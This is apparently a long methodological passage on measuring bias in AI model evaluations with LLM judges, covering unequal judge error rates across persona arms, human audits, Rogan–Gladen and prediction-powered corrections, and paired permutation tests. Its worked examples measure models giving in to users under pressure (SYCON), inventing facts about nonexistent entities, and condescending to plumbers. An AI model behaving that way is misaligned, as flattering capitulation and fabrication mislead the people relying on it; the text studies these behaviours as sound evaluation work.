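Gullen, Bearman and Johnson discussed the formula for shrinkage under equal errors in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968). When both error rates are 10 per cent, the factor is 0.8, as in the example above. They found the result somewhat reassuring because it meant that classification errors could never make a difference look larger than it was, so a researcher who ignored them would at worst be too cautious.

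That reassurance assumes the classifier's error rates are the same under both personas. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification*, reported that medical screening tests violate the usual assumptions about error rates. At realistic error rates, most of the bias came from false positives, particularly from the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates.

The direction of the bias depends on which group's cases are detected more reliably. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a test with a sensitivity of 97.5 per cent in vaccinated people and 92.5 per cent in unvaccinated people. The estimated odds ratio was about 9 per cent too high, so the vaccine looked less effective than it was. Swapping the two sensitivities made the odds ratio about 4 per cent too low, so the vaccine looked more effective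 than it was.

Unlike the researchers in many medical studies, the tester in a persona test knows which group every reply belongs to, because she wrote the cues. A researcher who works from real chat logs may have to guess each user's race or gender from a name, which adds another source of error. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested such guesses on North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. When they treated a classifier's best guess as the voter's race, they understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters by 36 to 65 per cent, depending on the classifier.

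They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only half of the voters, and that the ones it left out were disproportionately older Black people. Its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. An LLM judge can distort a persona comparison in the same way if it declines to score replies more often in one arm, so testers should count missing verdicts separately for each arm.

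### False positives, missed cases and reversed gaps

How much harm an unequal error does depends on how common the behaviour is. If the true rate p is the same in both arms, the false gap is

(f₁ − f₂)(1 − p) + (s₁ − s₂)p.

When the behaviour is rare, nearly all the replies are harmless, so differences in the false-positive rate matter most. If the true rate is 10 per cent under both personas, a 4-point difference in the false-positive rate creates a false gap of 3.6 points, while the same difference in sensitivity creates a false gap of only 0.4 points.

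The tester measured rates of 12 per cent for nurses and 16 per cent for plumbers. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80 per cent for both personas and its false-positive rate for nurses is 5 per cent. The true rate for nurses is then about 9.3 per cent. If the true rate for plumbers is the same, a false-positive rate of 9.4 per cent for them would account for the whole 4-point gap. That is about 40 extra mistakes in about 907 harmless replies, which a tester who reads a few dozen of them could easily miss.

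Sensitivity matters more when the behaviour is common. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which an LLM judge compares two versions of a product. Suppose the product is a customer support assistant, and the judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The new version raises the true success rate from 63 to 65 per cent. The judge's specificity is 95 per cent for both versions, but its sensitivity is 90 per cent for the old one and 87 per cent for the new one. The measured rates are

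old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.5855
new: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.5830.

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a quarter-point decline. The judge is still quite accurate for both versions, but a 3-point difference in sensitivity was enough to reverse the result. Small persona effects can be reversed in the same way.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes that even frontier models often disagree with one another, so a researcher who chooses one to label data is also choosing its errors. If those errors vary with the group or condition under study, they will bias the estimate, and the bias will depend on the model. Two testers could score the same 2,000 replies with different judge models and reach different conclusions about plumbers.

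### An audit of six prompts

Crayton's experiment measured these errors in real model responses. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Each question appeared under six prompt conditions. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others pressed it to commit. The behaviour of interest was an unsupported claim about the invented entity, such as a plot summary of a nonexistent film. The prompts vary conversational pressure, not persona, so the error rates can't be assumed to apply to nurse and plumber personas, but the comparison has the same structure.

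The automatic scorer applied a set of rules and sent ambiguous replies to an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A combined scorer like this can also produce unequal errors when the judge's error rate differs from the rules' and more of one persona's replies go to the judge. Suppose the rules overstate the rate by 1 point on the replies they handle, and the judge overstates it by 9 points on the replies it receives. If 20 per cent of the nurses' replies and 60 per cent of the plumbers' replies go to the judge, the scorer overstates the rate by 2.6 points for nurses and 5.8 points for plumbers. This creates a false gap of 3.2 points, although neither the rules nor the judge errs more for plumbers.

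To check the scorer, Crayton drew a sample of 288 responses, with 48 from each condition, including eight from each model. Crayton used another language model, Mistral Large 3, to produce the reference labels, without giving it the hypotheses or the automatic labels.

The scorer did well overall. Its labels matched the reference on 92.4 per cent of the responses, and its F1 score was 0.916. F1 is a common measure of accuracy that combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged responses that really have the behaviour. It runs from 0 to 1, and the formula is

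F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong flags and FN the number of missed cases. Here there were 120 correct flags, 18 wrong ones and 4 missed cases, which gives 240/262. The formula leaves out the harmless responses that the scorer correctly passed, so it doesn't determine the false-positive rate.

The table breaks the result down by condition, under Crayton's names for the prompts. The last column follows from the published counts.

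| Condition | Harmless responses | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 21 | 7 | 33.3% | +14.6 | 0.89 |
| Soft cue | 38 | 1 | 2.6% | −4.2 | 0.78 |
| Neutral | 25 | 1 | 4.0% | +2.1 | 0.98 |
| Existence | 32 | 3 | 9.4% | +4.2 | 0.88 |
| Confidence | 28 | 5 | 17.9% | +10.4 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | +2.1 | 0.98 |

The false-positive rates range from 2.6 to 33.3 per cent. Reporting F1 for each condition would not have revealed the problem, because the Spontaneous and Existence conditions have nearly the same F1 even though their signed errors differ by about 10 points.

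However, these rates come from very few responses. The 33.3 per cent is 7 out of 21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 to 55 per cent. Crayton could not reject the hypothesis that all six conditions had the same false-positive rate (p = 0.105). The largest difference between any two conditions was also not significant after correction for the 15 possible pairs. The audit therefore doesn't establish that the scorer's false-positive rate varied with the prompt, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

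Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 288 responses and wrongly flagged only one of the 21 harmless Spontaneous responses, compared with seven for the original scorer. In the Authority condition, it wrongly flagged two, compared with one for the original scorer. Its overall F1 of 0.941 was only slightly higher than the original scorer's and does not show this change in how the errors were distributed across conditions.

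Crayton found a much clearer difference in sensitivity in a side check on SYCON, a test of whether models give in to users over several turns. Under a neutral prompt, the model accepted the user's claim in 183 turns, according to the reference labels, and an automatic judge written for this check caught 35.5 per cent of them. Under a prompt that asserted the claim, the judge caught 69.1 per cent of 246 such turns. If the model accepted the claim in 60 per cent of turns under both prompts, this difference in sensitivity alone would create a false gap of about 20 percentage points. The judge was not the published one, so the result is not evidence against earlier work with SYCON.

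### The same comparison on matched cases

Error rates don't directly show how far off a particular comparison is. To measure that, Crayton collected responses to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question, 50 per model. Neutral was a request to reconsider. Certainty-only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Confidence also included a statement that the entity existed and a request to answer without hedging. Existence×Directness was an instruction to assume that the entity existed and answer directly.

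Mistral Large 3 labelled all 1,200 responses, so Crayton could calculate each difference twice, once from the automatic labels and once from the reference labels. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Automatic labels | Reference labels | Automatic minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) |
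| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) |

With the automatic labels alone, Certainty-only appeared to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. Using the reference labels reduced this estimate to 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The prompt may still have a small effect, but the experiment doesn't establish one. The other two comparisons kept the same sign, though the gap between Confidence and Neutral shrank by more than a third.

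The scorer misjudged the difference between two prompts when its errors on them were unequal. Its rate for the Neutral prompt was 39.7 per cent, close to the reference rate of 40.0, but its rate for Certainty-only was 6.7 points too high, so it misjudged the difference between them by about 7 points. It also overstated the rates for Confidence, by 4.0 points, and Existence×Directness, by 3.7 points, but these errors almost cancelled when the two prompts were compared.

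That last comparison is hard to interpret even when the scoring is accurate. A model told to assume that a film exists may be following the instruction when it describes the plot, whereas a model that does so under pressure from a confident user is giving in. Crayton treats this difference as a change in what the experiment measures, which better labels can't fix.

The reference labels come from a language model, Mistral, and nobody checked them against human judgements. A second model, MiniMax M3, labelled the same 1,200 responses and disagreed with Mistral on 4.75 per cent of them. With its labels, the three differences were +2.3, +10.7 and −19.0 points, each in the same direction as with Mistral's. But two language models can share mistakes, and a few changed labels matter when a difference is small. Changing seven of the 600 reference labels behind the Certainty-only comparison would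 reduce its gap to zero, while the comparison between Confidence and Existence×Directness would need 50 changes.

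## Auditing the classifier and correcting its results

Suppose the judge flags 22 per cent of replies to nurses and 30 per cent of replies to plumbers, as in the earlier example where the assistant treated both groups the same. To find out how much of the gap comes from the judge, the tester audits it by having people label a sample of the replies and comparing their labels with the judge's.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

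She should sample replies at random from every arm she plans to compare. Each question has five replies per arm, and each trade shares its questions with a partner job. For each question, she can pick one of the five trade–job pairs at random and take both replies. That gives her 200 replies from each main arm, and each reply has a one in five chance of selection. Doing the same in all eight arms gives 1,600 replies, which would take about 13 hours to read at half a minute each.

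Keeping the pairs together matters because some questions are harder to judge than others. If the plumbers' sample happened to contain more questions about gas leaks, the judge might look worse on plumbers for that reason alone.

The labellers use the same rubric, blinding and random order as the judge. They don't see its verdicts, which could sway them. Crayton used language models as raters, but a persona test needs human labels because a second model may make the same mistakes as the judge.

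Suppose the labels come out as follows.

| | Nurses | Plumbers |
|---|---|---|
| Condescending, flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Condescending, missed | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 152 | 136 |

The tester should publish all four counts for each arm, because readers can calculate any accuracy measure from them. Here the sensitivity is 90 per cent in both arms, but the false-positive rate is 5 per cent (8/160) for nurses and 15 per cent (24/160) for plumbers.

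### Why a sample of hard cases misstates accuracy

Since most replies are easy to judge, an auditor may want to label more of the difficult ones. Crayton drew a balanced sample of 288 responses and a second sample of 550 that deliberately included more of the pressure prompts and of the ambiguous responses that the rules had passed to an LLM judge. The scorer's F1 was 0.916 in the balanced sample and 0.669 in the second.

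The choice of sample also affected which condition had the higher precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the hard sample, precision was slightly lower for the Authority prompt than for Spontaneous (63.3 against 68.4 per cent), but in the balanced sample it was much higher (96.6 against 79.4 per cent). The counts are small and many of the intervals overlap, so chance may explain the change of order.

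Precision depends on how common the behaviour is in the sample, so it can change even if the judge's error rates don't. With the error rates given above for plumbers, 60 per cent of flags are correct when a fifth of the replies are condescending, and 86 per cent are correct when half are.

A hard sample can also distort measurements of the behaviour itself. According to the reference labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 25 points higher under the Authority prompt than under the Existence prompt in one set of ordinary cases, but 5 points lower in the hard cases. Crayton gives no intervals for these figures, so they are only an illustration. Hard cases help a tester find the kinds of error a judge makes, but she should exclude them when estimating its error rate.

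### How many labels

The smaller the difference in error rates, the more labels it takes to detect it. Crayton estimated that detecting the largest gap in the balanced audit, between false-positive rates of 2.6 and 33.3 per cent, takes about 20 harmless responses per arm. Detecting a ten-point gap at rates of around 20 to 30 per cent takes about 292. Neither estimate accounts for the tendency of responses from the same model to resemble one another, so both are probably too low.

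The standard formula for an 80 per cent chance of detection gives almost the same answer as Crayton's 292. For the rates of 5 and 15 per cent above, it gives about 140 harmless replies per arm, so the tester's 160 are adequate. But in the earlier example with measured rates of 12 and 16 per cent, false-positive rates of 5 and 9.4 per cent could explain the whole gap. Detecting the difference between those false-positive rates takes about 540 harmless replies per arm, or roughly 600 replies per arm counting the condescending ones.

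Crayton recommends starting with a matched audit large enough to confirm or reject the direction of the gap, and collecting more labels only if the result needs a correction and the audit is representative enough to support one.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, she can work back from the measured rate m to the true rate p. Solving the earlier formula, m = sp + f(1 − p), for p gives

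p = (m − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With each arm's own error rates, it gives

nurses: (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20
plumbers: (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20.

The false gap disappears. Now suppose the tester pools the two arms to get a single specificity. The judge wrongly flagged 32 of the 320 harmless replies, so the pooled specificity is 0.90 and f is 0.10:

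nurses: (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.15
plumbers: (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25.

The false gap has grown from 8 points to 10. When the correction uses the same error rates for every persona, it divides the measured gap by s − f, which cannot shrink the gap or change its direction as long as the judge is better than guessing. A pooled correction therefore can't fix errors that occur at different rates for different personas, which are the errors that matter most in a persona test.

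Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two models instead of two personas. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an LLM judge marked the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge Mistral Large made it look 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction with shared error rates widened this apparent gap to 33.0 points. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected estimate ran from −49.3 to −19.4, which made the wrong result look conclusive. With a different judge, the raw estimate also had the wrong sign, and the correction moved it from −11.5 to −21.8 points.

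The quantity s − f is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33, the figure Fiedler reports.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each side of a comparison, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both sides, but an interval that includes zero doesn't make this safe. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero. But correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

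### Correcting with a small audit

Using separate error rates for each arm removes this bias, but these rates are hard to estimate well from a small audit. Crayton applied the correction to the Confidence and Neutral prompts, using the 48 responses per arm from the balanced audit.

| | Confidence | Neutral | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 51.0% | 39.7% | 11.3 |
| Specificity in the audit | 82.1% | 96.0% | |
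| Corrected | 40.3% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Reference labels | 47.0% | 40.0% | 7.0 |

The corrected gap of 3.2 points has a 95 per cent interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so it is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The specificity for Confidence was estimated from 28 harmless responses, five of which the scorer wrongly flagged. With four wrong flags, the corrected gap would have been 5.6 points, and with six, 0.4 points. One response matters this much because the formula applies the audit's error rate to the whole arm. Crayton concludes that such a correction can't replace labelling the matched responses directly when that is feasible.

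The uncorrected result looks more precise only because it ignores uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes it. The variance of the corrected rate in one arm is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and condescending replies in the audit. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the judge-scored replies, from the false-positive rate and from the sensitivity. Dividing by (s − f)² makes all three larger, especially when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one wrong label to each audit count, so that a judge that catches all 20 of 20 condescending replies isn't treated as perfect.

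In a simulation with 1,000 machine labels and 200 human ones, the corrected 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the raw machine labels almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

For the nurses and plumbers, with 200 audited replies and 800 others per arm, the formula gives a corrected gap of 0 with an interval of ±9.2 points. The largest source of uncertainty is the plumbers' false-positive rate. If the tester collected 4,000 replies per arm but kept the same audit, the interval would narrow only to ±7.9 points.

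Lee and colleagues propose a way to get more from a fixed number of labels. The tester labels a pilot sample with about ten harmless and ten condescending replies, then uses the classifier's error rates on it to decide how many more of each to label. In this example, she would label 2.5 to 3 harmless replies for every condescending one, compared with four in a random sample. But she can't tell which replies are condescending until people label them. If she looks for them among the flagged replies, her harmless examples will also include too many flagged ones, and her estimate of the false-positive rate will be too high unless she weights the replies to compensate.

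She may not need the judge at all, because the human labels alone give a gap of 0 ± 7.8 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected machine labels to do better than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 89 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent, and about 93 per cent when it is 10 per cent. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

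### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although those labels also show directly how often the assistant talks down. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the error rates. It takes the average machine label on the unaudited replies and subtracts the rectifier, which is the average amount by which the machine labels exceed the human labels in the audit.

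For the nurses, the judge wrongly flagged eight of the 200 audited replies and missed four, so the rectifier is (8 − 4)/200, or 2 percentage points. For the plumbers, it wrongly flagged 24 of 200 and missed four, so the rectifier is (24 − 4)/200, or 10 points. If the judge flags 22 per cent of the unaudited replies for the nurses and 30 per cent for the plumbers, both corrected rates are 20 per cent.

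The 95 per cent interval for one arm is

estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_machine/N),

where n is the number of audited replies and N the number of others. σ²_error is the variance of the machine label minus the human label, and σ²_machine is the variance of the machine labels. When the judge agrees with the labellers on almost every reply, σ²_error is small and a few human labels go a long way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses this variance through the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a tester with rough values from a pilot can estimate the width before paying for labels.

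A poor judge can make the basic method less precise than using human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every machine label by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than with human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.63 for nurses and 0.46 for plumbers, where the judge is worse.

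The table compares the methods on the example, treating replies as independent.

| Method | Estimated gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only, 1,000 per arm | 8 | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| Human labels only, 200 per arm | 0 | −7.8 to 7.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | −9.2 to 9.2 |
| Prediction-powered | 0 | −7.4 to 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, with the best weights | 0 | −5.9 to 5.9 |

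The interval from the machine labels is the narrowest and the only one that excludes the true gap. Even the best of the other intervals is consistent with a real gap of 4 points in either direction. Having people label all 2,000 replies would narrow the interval to ±3.5 points.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the audited replies come from the same distribution as the rest, which random sampling within each arm guarantees. It also assumes that the audit labels weren't used to develop the judge, so the tester can't revise her rubric on these replies and then use them for the correction. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that its tests and intervals had the stated error rates. An earlier correction from 2020 achieved this only under very strong assumptions.

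The method can fail when the tester reuses an old audit. If the assistant has become more condescending since the audit, there are more condescending replies for the judge to miss, so the average error changes even if the sensitivity and specificity don't. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that situation, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is condescending. That condition can fail if, for example, the new replies are longer and length affects the judge's errors.

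In Fiedler's biology comparison, a tuned prediction-powered estimate with separate audits for the two models got the sign right. With Mistral Large as the judge, though, it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference of 4.8. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate audits gave −0.2, with an interval from −63.5 to 52.8, which is too wide to be useful. When J is close to zero, the tester should find a better judge before trying other correction formulas.

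### Design-based supervised learning

A tester may want more than a simple difference, such as a regression that estimates the effect of the persona while allowing for the topic of the question. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

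Here g is a prediction of the human label from the machine label and other known features. R is 1 if a person labelled the reply and 0 otherwise, Y is the human label, and π is the probability of the tester selecting that reply for the audit.

Suppose the probability of auditing a reply, π, is 0.2 and the prediction, g, is 0.3. An unaudited reply keeps the value 0.3. An audited reply gets 0.3 + 0.7/0.2 = 3.8 if the labeller found it condescending and 0.3 − 0.3/0.2 = −1.2 if not. Neither 3.8 nor −1.2 makes sense as a label for a single reply, but over repeated draws of the audit, a reply's corrected value averages to its human label, however bad the prediction was. The tester then runs her regression on the corrected values. To keep the predictions independent of the labels used to correct them, she splits the replies into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

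The method requires her to know π for every reply, and π must never be zero. It can vary between replies, so she can have people label half of the flagged replies and a tenth of the others. That would take 408 labels for the two main arms, about the same as before, and would turn up more of the judge's false positives. If she audited only flagged replies, π would be zero for the rest, and no formula could correct for the cases the judge missed.

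In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet the 95 per cent confidence intervals from the uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. They also used an older language model, Flan-UL2, to estimate how common various categories were in sets of about 500 texts, with 100 expert labels for each set. For misinformation, the machine labels were 77.6 per cent accurate and the estimated rate was off by 9.0 points. The correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxicity, the machine labels were only 56.6 per cent accurate, and the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone. The correction made the results valid in both cases, but it hardly reduced the need for human labels when the classifier was weak.

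A simpler option in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is to replace the machine labels with human ones where they exist and keep the rest. This leaves most of the error. If a fifth of the replies were audited, the false gap between nurses and plumbers would only fall from 8 points to 6.4.

Whichever method she uses, the tester should save the judge's probabilities, if available, as well as its yes-or-no verdicts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that choosing probabilities or verdicts can materially affect how much precision a correction gains from the machine labels.

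### When the labellers disagree

These corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. But people will disagree about what counts as condescending, and if the labellers share a bias, the corrected result will have it too.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated two labellers whose errors tended to fall on the same difficult items. Combining their labels didn't remove the shared errors. In a regression whose true coefficient was 1, the estimate was too low by at least 0.4 in every scenario, and none of the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value. Yet the overall rate of the behaviour estimated from the same labels was within a percentage point of the true rate. Human labels, like a classifier's, can therefore give an accurate average even when comparisons based on them are wrong.

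The remedy is to have an expert, or a panel with a fixed procedure, settle some of the cases. Chew and Williams suggest auditing 10 to 20 per cent of the data and adjudicating 10 to 25 per cent of the audited items, with most of the effort on disagreements. The expert must also see some agreed cases, because two labellers can agree and both be wrong. If the tester's labellers disagree on 50 of the 400 replies in the main arms, she could send the expert a random 40 of those and a random 35 of the 350 they agree on. She has to record these selection probabilities (80 and 10 per cent), because the method uses the expert's verdicts to correct the labellers' verdicts, then uses the corrected verdicts to correct the judge's.

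In most of their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. It made almost no improvement when the labellers were so unreliable that their verdicts barely predicted the expert's.

Adjudication produces a label under one procedure, but that label may not match what the tester meant by condescension. A panel of researchers might see nothing condescending in a remark that most plumbers would find insulting. Lee and colleagues note that where people systematically disagree, the tester may have to estimate a distribution of judgements. For the advice questions, that could be the share of labellers who find each reply condescending, reported separately for labellers with and without experience in a trade.

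### Retain, qualify, reject or quarantine

Crayton's protocol ends with a decision about each comparison, based on rules set before anyone sees the results. The tester states how large an error in the gap she would tolerate, and whether she is making a claim about the gap's size or only its direction.

The researcher keeps the claim if it passes four checks: the prompts differ only in the feature she meant to compare, the audit measured errors in each arm, the audited replies are representative of those in the test, and the gap still meets the rule she set in advance when human labels replace the judge's on the same matched replies. She qualifies the claim if the gap meets only a weaker rule, also set in advance. For example, the audit may support "more condescending to plumbers" but not "8 points more". She rejects the claim if a sufficiently reliable audit of matched replies contradicts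 it.

If the prompts, the labelling or the audit aren't good enough to answer the question, she quarantines the claim, which means she draws no conclusion from it for now. Crayton quarantined the comparison between Authority and Existence even though the reference labels showed a gap of 15.0 points (interval 6.3 to 24.3). The Existence prompt allowed a hypothetical answer, so the comparison failed the first check.

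In the nurse and plumber example, the tester would reject the claim of an 8-point gap, since the best interval runs from −5.9 to 5.9. But she could not claim that the assistant treats the two groups equally, because a 4-point gap would also fit the data. If she changed the cue, the rubric or the judge version, she would need a new audit.

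## Testing the difference in scores

If all 2,000 replies were independent, the gap between flag rates of 16 per cent for tradespeople and 12 per cent for people in other jobs would have a p-value of about 0.01. But the replies answer only 200 questions, so the test has to allow for similarity between replies to the same question. Even a test that does this can't remove classifier error from the scores.

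There is little official guidance on this kind of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a government network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, does not cover how to interpret results or evaluate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the newer statistical advice is about comparing different models' scores on the same questions. It also applies to personas, because testing one model under two cues produces data of the same form as testing two models.

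### Five replies to one question

Some questions invite condescension whoever asks them. If the assistant talks down in one reply about how to boil an egg, it will probably do so in the other four. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between questions, and it is 1 if all replies to a question get the same score. With m replies per question, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be for independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

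design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five replies and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 replies in an arm therefore estimate its rate about as well as 294 independent replies would (1,000/3.4).

Repeating a task can add almost no information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on how language models edit program code, with 13 replicates of each of 36 tasks. The design effect for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 replicates provided about as much information as one. The original sample-size calculation no longer applied because it had treated the pairs as independent.

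### Averaging, subtracting and flipping signs

The simplest remedy is to reduce each question to a single number. The tester calculates the share of condescending replies to the question in each arm and subtracts one share from the other. Here are six questions from her set:

| Question | Tradespeople | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained carpet | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +0.4 |
| Parking fine | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +0.2 |
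| Lost parcel | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Noisy neighbour | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +0.2 |
| Burnt pan | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −0.2 |
| Broken zip | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +0.6 |

The average difference is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the cue has no effect, the two sets of replies to a question are interchangeable, so the carpet question was as likely to give −0.4 as +0.4. The tester can therefore flip the sign of any difference and get a result that was just as likely. The six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, and she calculates the average for each. In 16 of the 64, the average is at least 0.2 in either direction, so the p-value is 16/64, or 0.25. Six questions are too few to rule out chance, even with a gap of 20 points.

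This is a paired permutation test. Each flip moves all the replies to a question together, so the test allows for their similarity. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that tries every pattern of signs for up to 12 questions and a random sample of patterns for larger sets. With 200 questions, the tester might use 9,999 random patterns. She counts the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one, adds one, and divides by 10,000.

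The questions must also be independent. If ten are versions of the same question about a parking fine, she should average their scores first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, to measure how retraining changes a model's behaviour, and counted them as 30 units of evidence rather than 180.

### The size of the gap

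A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. For that, the tester reports the average difference with a 95 per cent confidence interval. If d̄ is the average of n differences and SD is their standard deviation, the interval is approximately

d̄ ± 1.97 × SD/√n.

Suppose the 200 differences average 0.04, a gap of 4 points, and have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

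She should also report the rates in both arms, because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is proportionally much larger than one from 12 to 16 per cent, though both are four points. Some papers give a standardised effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Here that is 0.04/0.30, or 0.13. A standardised effect size is useful when scores have no natural unit, but "one more condescending reply in every 25" is easier to judge.

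Checking whether the two arms' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference. Each arm's interval includes the variation between easy and difficult questions, but most of that variation cancels in the difference when both arms use the same questions. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is clearly significant.

### What goes wrong with an unpaired test

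The table shows the same 4-point gap under different analyses. The last two rows are for different data, because the standard deviation of the differences depends on how the assistant behaves.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, all replies independent | 1.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Unpaired, design effect of 3.4 | 2.9 | −1.6 to 9.6 | 0.16 |
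| Paired by question, SD 0.30 | 2.1 | −0.2 to 8.2 | 0.06 |
| Paired by question, SD 0.14 | 1.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | below 0.001 |

The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the cue changes the rate by a similar amount on every question, and 0.30 if it has a large effect on some questions and a small or opposite effect on others. In this example, treating all the replies as independent overstates the evidence when the standard deviation is above about 0.22 and understates it when the standard deviation is lower. An unpaired test that corrects for clustering accounts for the uncertainty in each group, but loses the benefit of asking both groups the same questions.

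*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a smaller benefit from pairing on real data. Six models answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference in scores from about 1.6 points to 1.3 and hardly changed which models differed significantly from each other. The models had similar scores but often answered different questions correctly, which limits how much pairing can help.

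### Which test fits which data

| Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no scores, different questions in each arm, one reply each | Fisher's exact test |
| Yes-or-no scores, same questions, one reply per cue | McNemar's test |
| Several replies per question, or scores on a scale | sign-flip test or paired t-test on the per-question differences |
| A result with no simple standard error, such as a ratio of rates | clustered bootstrap |
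| Several cues, jobs or names, with unequal numbers of replies | mixed model |

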